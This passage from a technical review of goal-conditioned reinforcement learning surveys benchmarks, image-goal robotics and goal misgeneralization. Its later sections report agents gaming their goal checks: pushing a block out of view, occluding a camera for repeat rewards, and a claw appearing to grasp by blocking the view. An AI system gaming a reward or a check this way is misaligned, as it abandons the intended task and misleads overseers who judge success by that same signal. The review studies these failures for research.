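The averages cover three training runs per setting. Outside the range, the new policy's success varied from 48% for stacking cubes to 100% for the easier version of pushing. When Jung and colleagues replaced a simple network with a Transformer, which is more powerful, success outside the range fell from 30% to 20% for the standard policy and rose from 59% to 69% for the bilinear one.

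Training targets between 0 and 30 cm differ by at most 30 cm, so the method, which adds a difference seen in training to an anchor, can reach at most 30 cm beyond that range. All seven simulated settings stayed within the corresponding limit.

In one task, a physical robot arm had to insert a pipette into a chosen hole of a 32-hole rack after demonstrations for only 10 of the holes. On the other 22, the bilinear policy succeeded in 50% of 110 trials and the standard policy in 18%. An arm that always used the same hole would succeed in at most 5%, so even the standard policy responded to goals not seen in training. In the other task, placing a mug on a plate, the success rates were 51% and 18% respectively, and failures became more common the further the plate was from the demonstrated region.

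Some of this should apply to reinforcement learning. The dot product in a two-stream value network is also bilinear, and any method that extrapolates in this way needs familiar differences. The theoretical guarantee doesn't carry over directly. Jung and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a small training error implies a small error on new goals, but they measure error as departure from what the demonstrator would do. A reinforcement learner has no demonstrator to match and must instead learn accurate values. If it can keep practising, though, it can try the new goals and correct itself.

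### Joining trips that were never joined

The classic explanation of stitching relies on bootstrapping. One of the two recorded maze trips goes A1–A2–B2, and the other goes B2–C2–C1. From the second trip, the agent learns that B2 has a value of 0.9 when the goal is C1. If the program relabels the first trip with the goal C1, the Bellman equation gives the move from A2 to B2 a value of 0.81 and the move from A1 to A2 a value of 0.73. The agent can then go from A1 to C1, although neither recorded trip covers the whole route.

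Learning from the next state's estimate is called *temporal-difference* (TD) learning. *Monte Carlo* methods, which include contrastive learning, instead learn from the rest of the recorded trip. The first trip never reached C1, so it provides no evidence that C1 is reachable from A1. Researchers therefore generally expected TD methods to stitch and Monte Carlo methods not to.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that the classic explanation of stitching requires trajectories that cross. An ant's path on a sheet of paper often crosses itself, but a fly's path through a room almost never does, and a robot's state has many more dimensions than the fly's position. If no two trajectories share a state, even a TD method depends on the network generalizing across similar states.

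One benchmark uses a small board where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. There are no walls, and every mistake can be undone. In the *Quarters* test, training episodes start with all the boxes in one quarter of a 6×6 board, and the agent must move them to an adjacent quarter. At test time, it must move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by combining two moves between adjacent quarters.

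With one box, the TD method (DQN with relabelled goals) was nearly perfect in training and in the test, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test. But DQN's test score fell as the number of boxes rose, reaching 0% with four. The agent often carried one box toward the final quarter before the others had reached the halfway quarter. This produced a board unlike any in training, and the agent then failed.

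In the second test, *Few-to-Many*, the agent has to move three boxes onto their targets, whereas in training one of the three is already in place. Every arrangement of boxes is familiar from training, but its pairing with the goal is new. The gap between training and test performance was small or almost zero for the TD methods, and small for most of the Monte Carlo methods. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of DQN, which did badly, probably because it explored poorly.

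Enlarging the value network narrowed the gap for both Monte Carlo and TD methods, and by more than switching from Monte Carlo to TD did. So agents can stitch without TD learning when all the states along the way are familiar, but TD learning is not enough when some are unfamiliar. However, the board is a very simple environment, and the agents chose actions directly from their value estimates. Robots usually need a separate policy network, which might stitch better or worse.

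### Goals farther away than any in training

Policies learn to reach nearby goals more easily than distant ones, so it would be useful if training on nearby goals were enough for them to reach distant ones too. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *horizon generalization* and connect it to *planning invariance*. A policy is planning invariant if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable waypoint on the way there.

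Suppose an agent in the eight-square maze acts perfectly for every goal up to two moves away. At A1, it is told to reach C1, which is four moves away. B2 is a waypoint two moves along the shortest route, and the agent would go north to reach it. If the agent is planning invariant, it also goes north for C1. The same argument works from the next square, so the agent acts correctly for all goals up to four moves away. Repeating the argument doubles this distance each time, until it covers the whole maze.

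The proof by Myers, Ji and Eysenbach applies to policies that minimize a quasimetric, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It also assumes that the agent already acts perfectly for every nearby goal from every state. A random policy is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores the goal, but it fails on near and far goals alike. The theorem covers new pairs of familiar states, but not states the agent has never visited.

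Myers and colleagues describe an agent's errors with a number η, the fraction of the success rate that remains after each doubling of the distance. They add up the success rate over all distances to get the agent's "reach", which is infinite if η is at least 0.5. An agent with infinite reach can still fail often at long distances. If it always succeeds at 10 metres, it succeeds 6% of the time at 160 metres with η = 0.5, and 41% of the time with η = 0.8.

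On a simple navigation task, contrastive agents that measured ordinary distance between embeddings had an η of about 0.5, while a version with a quasimetric network had an η of about 0.8. The agents that generalized best also gained the least when a planner gave them waypoints, as the theory predicts.

In a harder test, a simulated four-legged ant trained only on goals within 10 metres and was then tested on more distant ones. Some methods still succeeded some of the time, but none generalized perfectly. The quasimetric version also retained more success than standard contrastive learning in an S-shaped ant maze and with a humanoid, where the goals were up to 50 metres away.

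Bortkiewicz and colleagues found the opposite in Few-to-Many, where a quasimetric network learned more slowly and generalized worse. They suggest that letting distance depend on direction didn't help because every trip on their board takes equally long both ways. Their baseline also measured ordinary distance between embeddings, which already gives a network some of the same structure. The two results are compatible if a distance-like form helps in general, but letting distance depend on direction helps only in environments where some trips are harder one way than the other.

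### OGBench

The most widely comparable results come from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 85 datasets for offline learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't collect more. Each task has five pairs of start and goal, which vary slightly between attempts, and the main score is the average success rate over the five pairs.

The tasks fall into three groups. In locomotion, a point, an ant or a humanoid crosses a maze, or the ant dribbles a ball. In manipulation, a robot arm rearranges up to four cubes, operates a drawer and a window with locks, or presses buttons in a "Lights Out" puzzle, where each press also toggles the neighbouring buttons. In drawing, the agent reproduces a picture with brushes that behave like sand, fire or other materials. Many tasks are available with exact states or with camera images. Researchers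 were still using the benchmark in autumn 2026, for instance in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The *navigate* data for the mazes consists of long trips between random places. The *stitch* data has only trips of at most four cells, so the agent may have to join as many as eight of them to reach a goal. Park and colleagues compared six methods. The strongest in the mazes was usually HIQL, a hierarchical method in which one policy picks a nearby subgoal and another moves toward it. In the large ant maze, HIQL's success rate fell from 91% with the *navigate* data to 67% with the *stitch* data, while that of contrastive learning fell from 83% to 11%.

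When trained only on short trips, HIQL reached 94% of the ant's goals in the medium maze, 67% in the large one and 2% in the giant one, which is twice the size of the large one. A steady loss with each doubling of distance, as assumed in η, would be unlikely to produce such a sudden drop.

Progress since then has been uneven. The table compares the best scores of the six original methods with scores from two 2026 papers. In the maze rows, the 2026 score comes from one new method. In the other rows, it is the highest score in the newer paper's comparison.

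| Task, with exact states | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze, long trips in the data | 65% | 68% |
| Ant, giant maze, short trips only | 2% | 0% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, long trips in the data | 12% | 42% |
| One, two and three cubes, averaged | 37% | 88% |
| Cube, drawer and window | 51% | 91% |
| Button puzzle, 3×3 | 95% | 100% |
| Button puzzle, 4×4 | 26% | 100% |

*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the new maze method, which refines its subgoals from coarse to fine. The method more than tripled the humanoid's success when the data had long recorded trips. It also scored 0% when the data had only short ones, so better subgoals evidently didn't make up for the missing connections.

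### New arrangements of objects

The cube tasks test whether a method can combine moves from the recorded data. In that data, a program repeatedly picks up a random cube and puts it somewhere random or on another cube. The test goals require the arm to stack, swap or permute cubes. Contrastive learning had the highest originally reported score with three cubes, at 4%.

The 88% in the table belongs to the method that Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *PathBridger*, introduced. At each decision, their system

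1. proposes several states that the robot could reach within a fixed number of steps;
2. scores each candidate z by V(s, z) × V(z, g), which is high if z is easy to reach and the goal is easy to reach from there;
3. constructs a path of states to the best candidate, starting from a straight line and adding a learned correction;
4. works out which action leads from each state on the path to the next, carries out the first five, and starts again.

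Earlier hierarchical methods usually skip the third step and leave the route to the low-level policy. Choi and colleagues tested whether the explicit path matters by replacing it with HIQL's low-level policy in the simpler of their two versions. Average success over eight tasks fell from 61% to 46%. The stronger version, which can represent several quite different candidates at once, averaged 83%.

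It did less well on the button puzzles, solving 69% on the 3×3 board and 78% on the 4×4 board. The 100% scores belong to decoupled Q-chunking, another method in the comparison, which learns values for whole sequences of actions. To find the weakness, the experimenters computed a correct solution for each puzzle and gave the simpler version of PathBridger the next board in that solution. When they supplied this board as the commanded goal and the system still chose its own subgoals, it solved 40% of the 3×3 puzzles and 52% of the 4×4 ones. When they supplied the board directly as the subgoal, it solved 99% of both, which suggests that the arm could press the right button but the system often chose the wrong subgoal.

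The puzzles also show that a task can be hard even when its goal appears in the training data. A 3×3 board has only 512 patterns, so a program that presses buttons at random probably records most of them. The largest board, 4×6, has almost 17 million patterns, most of which can't be in the data. The best original score on that board was 12%.

### New environments

The evidence is weakest for the last kind of unseen goal. OGBench trains and tests its agents in the same maze. If someone moved the wall in the eight-square maze, an agent whose only input is its current square couldn't tell until it bumped into something. To handle such changes, it would need a map or camera images as input, and practice in many mazes.

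Matthews and colleagues used conditions as goals in Craftax because a full target state may not exist in a new world. Their agents carried out commands in new worlds, but the researchers did not hold back any goals for testing. Nikulski and colleagues combined new rewards with new dynamics, but only in a grid world. Robots have also been tested in new rooms and with new objects, though usually with goals given as images.

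### Coverage, goal descriptions and long chains of estimates

All the successes depend on what the training data covers, but the required coverage differs. The horizon theorem assumes competent short trips everywhere, and the bilinear policy needs the differences between goals to be familiar from training. Data that includes every place can still be inadequate. OGBench's *explore* data comes from an ant that keeps changing direction at random, so it covers the maze widely but shows very poor movement. With this data, HIQL's success fell from 96% to 37% in the medium maze and from 91% to 4% in the large one.

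Success also depends on how the goal is given to the network. HIQL moved a single cube to its target 15% of the time with exact states and 89% with camera images. But a quasimetric method that reached 75% of the ant's goals in the large maze from exact states reached none from images. Images contain roughly the same information as exact states in these tasks, so the difference must come from how easily each method can extract what it needs. The bilinear policy did best with an image network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures. It succeeded on 76% of goals outside the range with this network frozen, but on 45% when it had to learn to process images from the demonstrations alone. It still requires the goal as a few explicit numbers, and Jung and colleagues leave image goals to future work.

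Bootstrapping errors can build up over long distances. If each estimate depends on the one for the next step, a goal 400 steps away depends on a chain of 400 estimates. PathBridger's value function instead learns the value of a long trip from the values of two shorter ones, following an earlier method called transitive RL. In a deterministic world, V(s, g) is at least V(s, z) × V(z, g) for any waypoint z, so nine rounds of halving are enough to break 400 steps into single ones. During training, though, the waypoints come from the same recorded trip as the start and the goal. Choi and colleagues tested the ant only with the long-trip data, so their results don't show whether the method can join short recorded trips.

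Luck in the data also causes failures. One of OGBench's mazes has teleporters that sometimes send the agent to a dead end. Methods that learn only a value for each state tend to give too much weight to the lucky jumps, much as hindsight experience replay does. HIQL succeeded 42% of the time in this maze, compared with 91% in an ordinary maze of the same size. Contrastive learning's success rate fell less, from 83% to 53%.

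### What a success rate leaves out

Like average goal sensitivity, an average success rate can hide a goal that the agent never reaches. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) includes separate scores for each goal. For a point moving through the large maze, a standard method called implicit value learning reached the five goals 94%, 0%, 100%, 3% and 44% of the time, an average of 48%. Eleven of the thirteen methods reached the second goal at most 5% of the time, while contrastive learning, which was weak on most of the other goals, reached it 42% of the time.

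OGBench also ends each attempt as soon as the agent reaches the goal. A humanoid that throws itself at the target therefore gets the same score as one that stops there. In the mazes, success depends only on the agent's position. The score measures whether the agent arrives within a time limit, even though the benchmark's training objective rewards every step at the goal.

Most importantly for safety, a success rate counts all failures equally. An agent may stop just short of the target, freeze, break something on the way, or go directly to the wrong place. Jung and colleagues give more detail than most. They scored partial progress on the physical arm. When the standard policy failed, it got roughly halfway through the pipette task but only a fifth of the way through the mug task. It often failed to grasp the object, even though only the goal had moved. The earlier bilinear method tended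 to freeze when it fell behind the demonstration it was following.

These are failures of skill. An arm that instead inserted the pipette neatly into one of the ten demonstrated holes would be skilfully pursuing the wrong target, but its success rate would be the same.

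## Robots given a target image or position

Jung and colleagues specified their robot arm's goal with a few explicit numbers. Users of physical robots seldom have numbers for every relevant object, so many systems accept a photograph of the finished scene instead. A photograph is easy to take, but it is an observation rather than a full state, which affects both what the user can ask for and what counts as success.

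### Act2Goal

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Act2Goal*, built a system for a robot from their own company, AgiBot, whose only command is an image of how the scene should look at the end. They started from a video model that took written instructions and removed the language input. Each decision has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the current camera views and the goal image into arrays of numbers.
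2. A *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change, starts from random noise and refines it over several rounds into a series of frames leading from the current view to the goal. The frames are close together for the near future and sparse for the rest of the way.
3. A second network takes the world model's internal features and a reading of the robot's own posture, and outputs motor actions.
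4. The robot carries out only the near-term actions, and the cycle starts again with new camera images.

Given a start and an end, this model predicts the steps between them, whereas most world models predict the result of a given action. This approach assumes that a route exists.

The system is trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, with no reward or value function. Both networks first learn together from human demonstrations, one to predict frames and the other to predict actions. A second stage then trains the whole system using only the error in the predicted actions.

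On the physical robot, the success rates were:

| Task | Familiar | New | Best other method, familiar | Best other method, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a word on a whiteboard | 93% | 90% | 23% | 20% |
| Arrange desserts on a plate | 75% | 48% | 18% | 5% |
| Insert an object | 45% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

"New" means something different in each row. The new words were not among the 200 in the training data, although their letters were familiar. The new dessert scenes looked very different from those in training. In the last row, the robot had practised putting a metal part into a hole and then had to put a drink bottle into a cup holder.

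The writing task is the best evidence that a user can redirect the robot. If the familiar test words were equally likely, a policy that ignored its goal image would write the right one at most once in 200 attempts on average. The insertion task is weaker evidence, because a policy could infer what to do from the bottle and empty cup holder without using the goal image. Writing long words also depended on the sparse distant frames. When Zhou and colleagues replaced this scheme with a fixed planning horizon, success on new words of seven or more letters fell from 88% to 0%.

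In simulation, the system succeeded 52% to 80% of the time on four tasks in familiar scenes, but only 13% to 43% in unfamiliar ones. Another method did much better at moving a can in an unfamiliar scene (42% against 13%). The goal images in these tests came from successful runs of the same simulated scene, so they matched it in every irrelevant detail, and a person at home would rarely have such an image.

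The robot can also practise by itself. After each short stretch of actions, the program stores the resulting camera view as the goal and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce those actions for that goal. This uses the relabelling from hindsight experience replay without its Q-function. Success at putting the bottle into the cup holder was 30% when the goal was unseen and rose to 90% with practice, so the 90% measures fast adaptation.

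*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a more direct test of redirection. With the policy's weights frozen, changing only the goal image changed whether the robot put a bottle in front of a green block or on top of a purple one. After further training on demonstrations, the policy could also follow goal images that showed human hands instead of grippers.

### Planning in a learned model

Another approach has no goal-reaching policy at all. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC learns to predict how the features of a camera image will change after a given movement of the arm. Its training data was about 62 hours of robot video, with no labels for the task or for success. To reach a goal image, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

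‖P(actions; current view and arm position) − z_g‖₁

Here P represents the predicted features after those actions, z_g represents the features of the goal image, and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. The planner samples many random action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats. The robot executes the first action, takes a new image and plans again, taking about 16 seconds per action.

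The experimenters tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two labs that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. Pick-and-place succeeded 80% of the time with a cup and 65% with a box. Octo, an imitation policy they had trained on relabelled goal images, succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. But V-JEPA 2-AC needed three images for this task: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner switched between them on a fixed schedule, so the user specified part of the route as well as the result.

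*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removed the intermediate images. Its largest world model has 8 billion parameters and learned from recordings of 12 kinds of robot. In tests of 30 attempts per task, given a single final image, it grasped an object 67% of the time, lifted and held it 50% of the time, and completed pick-and-place 27% of the time.

A single goal image is harder to plan toward because the planner may have to make the match worse before it can make it better. In these tests, the arm started in the same pose as in the goal image and only the object differed, so reaching for the object moved the arm away from its goal pose. The planner looks five steps ahead, which helps only if the model predicts the later improvement accurately. In a simulated pushing task with the same difficulty, no model succeeded until its training compute reached about 10²² operations.

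Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a robot model that takes written instructions. It completed the pick-and-place task 53% of the time but never completed the lifting task, perhaps because words like "lift" are rare in its training data. The two systems had different training and controllers, so this isn't a fair comparison of target images and written instructions.

In *image-goal navigation*, a robot receives a photograph and has to travel to where it was taken. *One-Step World Models for Multi-Modal Goal Navigation* (Shen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses a world model to predict 11 future camera frames for each of 32 candidate routes. The planner favours routes whose predicted views look most like the target. For distant goals, the robot follows a stored sequence of images, heading for each in turn.

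The same planner can take a position instead of a photograph. It then scores a route by how close it ends to the target coordinates, with a penalty if the predicted view shows something close ahead. In simulations of five indoor scenes, the planner reached 73% of image goals and 50% of position goals. The comparison favours image goals because only those trials included a chain of intermediate targets. The world model had also trained on 500 trajectories from the scene being tested, so the tests used new goals in a familiar place.

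In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), a real robot arm used reinforcement learning from images alone, and after about an hour of practice it could reach the position shown in a target image. The main systems here from 2025 and 2026 rely on imitation or planning instead, so they are good evidence of how well robots can follow a commanded target but only indirect evidence of what reinforcement learning would produce.

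### What a photograph asks for

A full image specifies more than the task requires. *RoboCat* (2023) notes that it includes the lighting and the positions of irrelevant objects. It usually includes the robot as well. For *DexLatentWorld* (2026), the experimenters recorded goals by arranging the robot by hand and storing its joint positions with a depth image, so the goal includes a posture that the user may not care about.

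When a program compares images pixel by pixel, the irrelevant parts can outweigh the relevant one. Suppose a block covers 1% of an image and the arm covers 10%. An arm in the wrong place can then count about ten times as much as a missing block, so a tolerance loose enough to accept the misplaced arm would also accept the missing block. Some training methods use such a comparison. Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, count a stage of a demonstration as reached when the mean squared error between two images is below a threshold. Comparing learned features reduces this problem if the features respond more to objects than to pixels.

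Some evidence suggests that unnecessary detail in a goal can hurt performance. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), a policy given goal images succeeded 40% of the time in a scene with three objects, compared with 70% for a policy given simpler visual prompts. A person had to do the task first to make each goal image, and the experimenters suspect that small accidental shifts of other objects interfered with the policy.

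But robots can learn to ignore some differences. The mobile robot in *GR-VIP* (2026) docked in all ten low-light trials, and it could align itself with four kinds of object it hadn't been trained on. Training determines which differences such a policy ignores, though, and the user can't change that through the image.

Users often can't photograph the goal because the scene doesn't exist yet, so software has to create the goal image by editing the current view. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) warns that an unfaithful image misleads the policy from the first step. If the software shifts the background or adds an object that doesn't belong, that error becomes part of the goal the policy is given.

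A photograph also specifies too little. *Rearrangement* (2020) points out that an object missing from the image could be anywhere out of view, and that an image may not be able to show that one object should be inside another. Images don't show forces either. A jar with a loose lid can look the same as one with a tight lid, and a plug a millimetre short of making contact can look fully inserted. The image also leaves out what happens on the way. If the robot breaks a vase outside the frame while putting a cup on a shelf, the final view of the shelf is the same.

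### Goals as sets of acceptable states

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, address the first problem, that of asking for too much. The command in their method has two parts. The reference state g gives the desired values, and the query q is a list of ones and zeros that marks which of those values matter. A state s satisfies the command if

(1/n) × the sum over all i of q_i (s_i − g_i)² ≤ a fixed tolerance

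where n is the number of ones in q. For example, suppose a state consists of a box's two coordinates followed by an arm's two coordinates. The reference is (10, 20, 50, 60), the current state is (10, 21, 5, 5), and the tolerance is 1. With the query (1, 1, 0, 0), the error is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the box is close enough. With (1, 1, 1, 1), the error is over 1,200, because the arm is somewhere else.

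With relabelling, a state now counts as a success for every set that contains it, rather than for just one achieved goal. In one of the cube tasks the state has 28 numbers, so a single recorded state can be used for about 268 million different queries. The learning algorithm stays the same, but during training the program draws queries at random and gives them to the network along with the reference state.

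The experiments used simulated tasks from OGBench. Across five manipulation tasks and five learning algorithms, average success rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with goal sets. Networks trained only on the coordinates used to measure success in the benchmark reached 60.6%. In mazes with a moving point, where the state contains almost nothing irrelevant, all three versions reached about 47%. In the ant maze, goal sets lowered success from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another.

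A further test kept one set of weights and changed only the query:

| What has to match | Trained on full states | Trained on goal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Position of a cube in the air | 65% | 99% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position, angle and opening | 59% | 85% |
| Cube angle | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and angle | 52% | 29% |

With an ordinary goal-conditioned agent, the user can change where the cube should go. Goal sets add a new kind of redirection, because the user can also decide that the gripper matters and the cube doesn't. The last row shows that the network handles some queries better than others, possibly because the data contains too few suitable examples or because training on some queries interferes with others.

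The queries can express only some sets of states. They can require the cube to be at a given height, but not "anywhere on the shelf", because a zero in the query lets a coordinate take any value, including one beyond the shelf's edge. A user could try to protect a vase by including its current position in the command, but the robot would still satisfy the command if it knocked the vase over and put it back. The method also needs exact state variables. Vélez García and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and note that a version for cameras would need learned equivalents of these variables, such as a separate representation for each object.

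### A matching view of the wrong state

"The camera shows this picture" is still a condition on a single moment, so it doesn't depend on history. But it identifies states by their appearance, and states that look alike, such as A1 and C1 in the maze with only wall sensors, can differ in the respect the user cares about. Roboticists call this *perceptual aliasing*, which *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) defines as two different scenes producing the same observation. In the room used for *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), similar chairs stood along three walls, so a robot facing a wall could not easily tell which one it was.

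One way to tell similar-looking places apart is to compare sequences of views, as in *Scaling Local Control to Large-Scale Topological Navigation* (2019). Two corridors may look the same at one point but different a few metres earlier. The robot uses this history to work out which state it is in, even though the goal depends only on the state.

Aliasing is more serious when the robot's own actions can produce the misleading view. Suppose a block is on a table next to a closed drawer, and the user wants it in the drawer. The goal image shows a bare table and a closed drawer. The robot can put the block away in five steps, with an 80% chance of success, or push it off the far side of the table, out of view, in two steps with a 90% chance. With a reward of 1 on first arrival and γ = 0.9, the scores are:

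| Plan | Goal: the view matches the image | Goal: the block is in the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Put the block in the drawer | 0.8 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Push the block off the table | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |

The image goal favours the wrong plan, and removing the discount doesn't help, because 0.9 is still more than 0.8. Relabelling can't correct this either, because an attempt that ends with the block on the floor and one that ends with it in the drawer produce the same hindsight image, so they count as successes for the same goal.

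The method affects how likely the shortcut is. A planner that minimises the difference between predicted and desired views does not favour the drawer if its model predicts the same view either way. An imitation policy is more likely to use the drawer, because the people in the demonstrations did.

Covering the lens wouldn't work when the goal is a picture of a table, because a dark image doesn't match it. It would work if the test were "no block is visible". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward depends on how many messes it sees, so it could do well by not looking. *MONA* (2025) includes a simulated version of the problem. An agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects this. The agent can collect the reward several times if it first pushes another block in front of the camera.

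*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how researchers in 2017 trained a robot claw to grasp objects by having people compare video clips of its behaviour. All the clips came from one angle, and the agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This training used human judgements rather than a goal image, but the failure is the same, because the agent was rewarded for producing a view and found an easier way to produce it than grasping the object.

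Replacing the human judges with a network doesn't remove the problem. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a policy to open a drawer, using rewards from a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, only success rose. The effect also appeared on a physical robot. The experimenters removed it by scoring each attempt a second time on images edited to put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no extra reward.

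A robot can also misread an image when nothing in its training encourages it to. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that has to shelve a book. In the first image, the book is near the gripper but looks as if it is in it. If the planner treats the image as accurate, the robot drives to the shelf and tries to put down a book it isn't holding. If the planner allows for the possibility that the gripper is empty, the robot tries to place the book, then goes back, grasps it and tries again. In *StopWatch* (2026), where simulated robots search for a named kind of object, mistakes about whether the object was in view caused 43% of the failures, and mistakes about its distance caused another 26%.

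### What trials on physical robots can establish

These trials show, as no simulation can, that a single trained system can follow many different targets with real cameras, friction and imperfect motors, including some targets it never encountered in training. Exact success rates are much less certain. The 27% success rate for pick-and-place in Zholus and colleagues' tests comes from 8 successes in 30 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 46%. The navigation robot in *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) succeeded in all five of its trials, but a robot that succeeds only 55% of the time would do the same in about one of every twenty sets of five. The paper says that so few trials are not a statistical benchmark.

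Success rates also depend on the details of each task. With the box, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 65% of pick-and-place trials but only 25% of grasp-only trials, although pick-and-place also requires a grasp. The experimenters tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked, and a user with a different camera position may get worse results.

The most important detail for image goals is how the experimenters decide that the robot has succeeded. In the five-trial test, success meant a final view consistent with the goal image, with no collision or human help. *Efficient Image-Goal Navigation with Representative Latent World Model* (2025) reports 6 successes in 9 trials and cites the similarity between the final view and the goal image as evidence. The 2018 work on reinforcement learning from images measured pushing by a learned distance between images, because the puck's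 true position was unavailable during training. Measures like these can't detect a matching view of the wrong state, because they rely on comparing images, as the robot does. *World-in-World* (2025) instead requires the agent to come within half a metre of where the goal image was taken, which tests the state.

Even a correct check of the final state doesn't measure what happened on the way. In Zholus and colleagues' pick-and-place trials, an attempt counted as a success if the object ended up in the right place, however many times the robot had dropped it. That is a fair test of whether the robot reached the commanded goal, but moving a full glass of water would need a different test, because dropping the glass would spill the water.

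## Tests of which target a trained agent pursues

An agent can skilfully pursue a target other than its commanded goal. For example, a robot arm might insert a pipette neatly into the wrong hole. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. They suggest that this may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states.

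### Agents that are never told their target

The original demonstrations used ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which have no goal input, so only the reward during training ties them to a target. In one experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner region of randomly generated mazes. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. In CoinRun, an agent can similarly learn to head for the end of the level rather than the coin, because the coin is at the end of every level.

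In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this result and traced it to the colour channel that the agent happened to use to detect the line. A digital image stores separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line. The agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it could not detect the red line, rather than because it preferred yellow.

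DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a set order. During training, an expert visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the expert. The intended goal was a history-domain goal, since the order of the visits counted, but the agent learned a different kind of goal, "be close to the expert", which is a condition on a single moment.

None of these cases requires a goal stored inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the failure by the agent's behaviour in the test, where it could achieve the intended goal but acts in line with another goal that was also consistent with training. An experimenter therefore has to show that the agent is still skilled in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in a game where a mouse collects keys and opens chests. The mouse can reach at most three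 chests in the relevant test levels, so if it carries more than three keys, it is skilfully collecting keys that it can't use.

### One score for each object

These demonstrations each cover a few agents and one or two competing cues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested far more combinations. Their agents see an 8×8 maze as a colour image and receive a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other move. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which gives 12 possible objects.

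A separate agent trained on each object. Copies of each agent then trained further, each on one of the eight red or black objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with distractors, objects that gave no reward.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. This made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the experimenters recorded which object, if any, it reached first within 200 steps. Agents trained without distractors had encountered only one object at a time, so their training never required them to choose consistently between two.

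The choices were mostly consistent anyway. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If the scores of objects A and B are V_A and V_B, the predicted chance that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A scores 200 points more than B, and B scores 200 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 91% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent with circular preferences, like the trader with the apples, pears and quinces, would have failed this test.

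One number per object predicts the agents' choices in mazes with many different layouts, which is evidence that their behaviour is organised around which object they reach. But each result pools 100 mazes, so it doesn't show how much an agent's choice depends on which object is nearer.

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows what each agent learned to value. Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. The cross had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black.

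Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, which rewarded neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and produced only a weak preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on another red object before the red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. In such cases, reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably.

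### Predicting preferences from training

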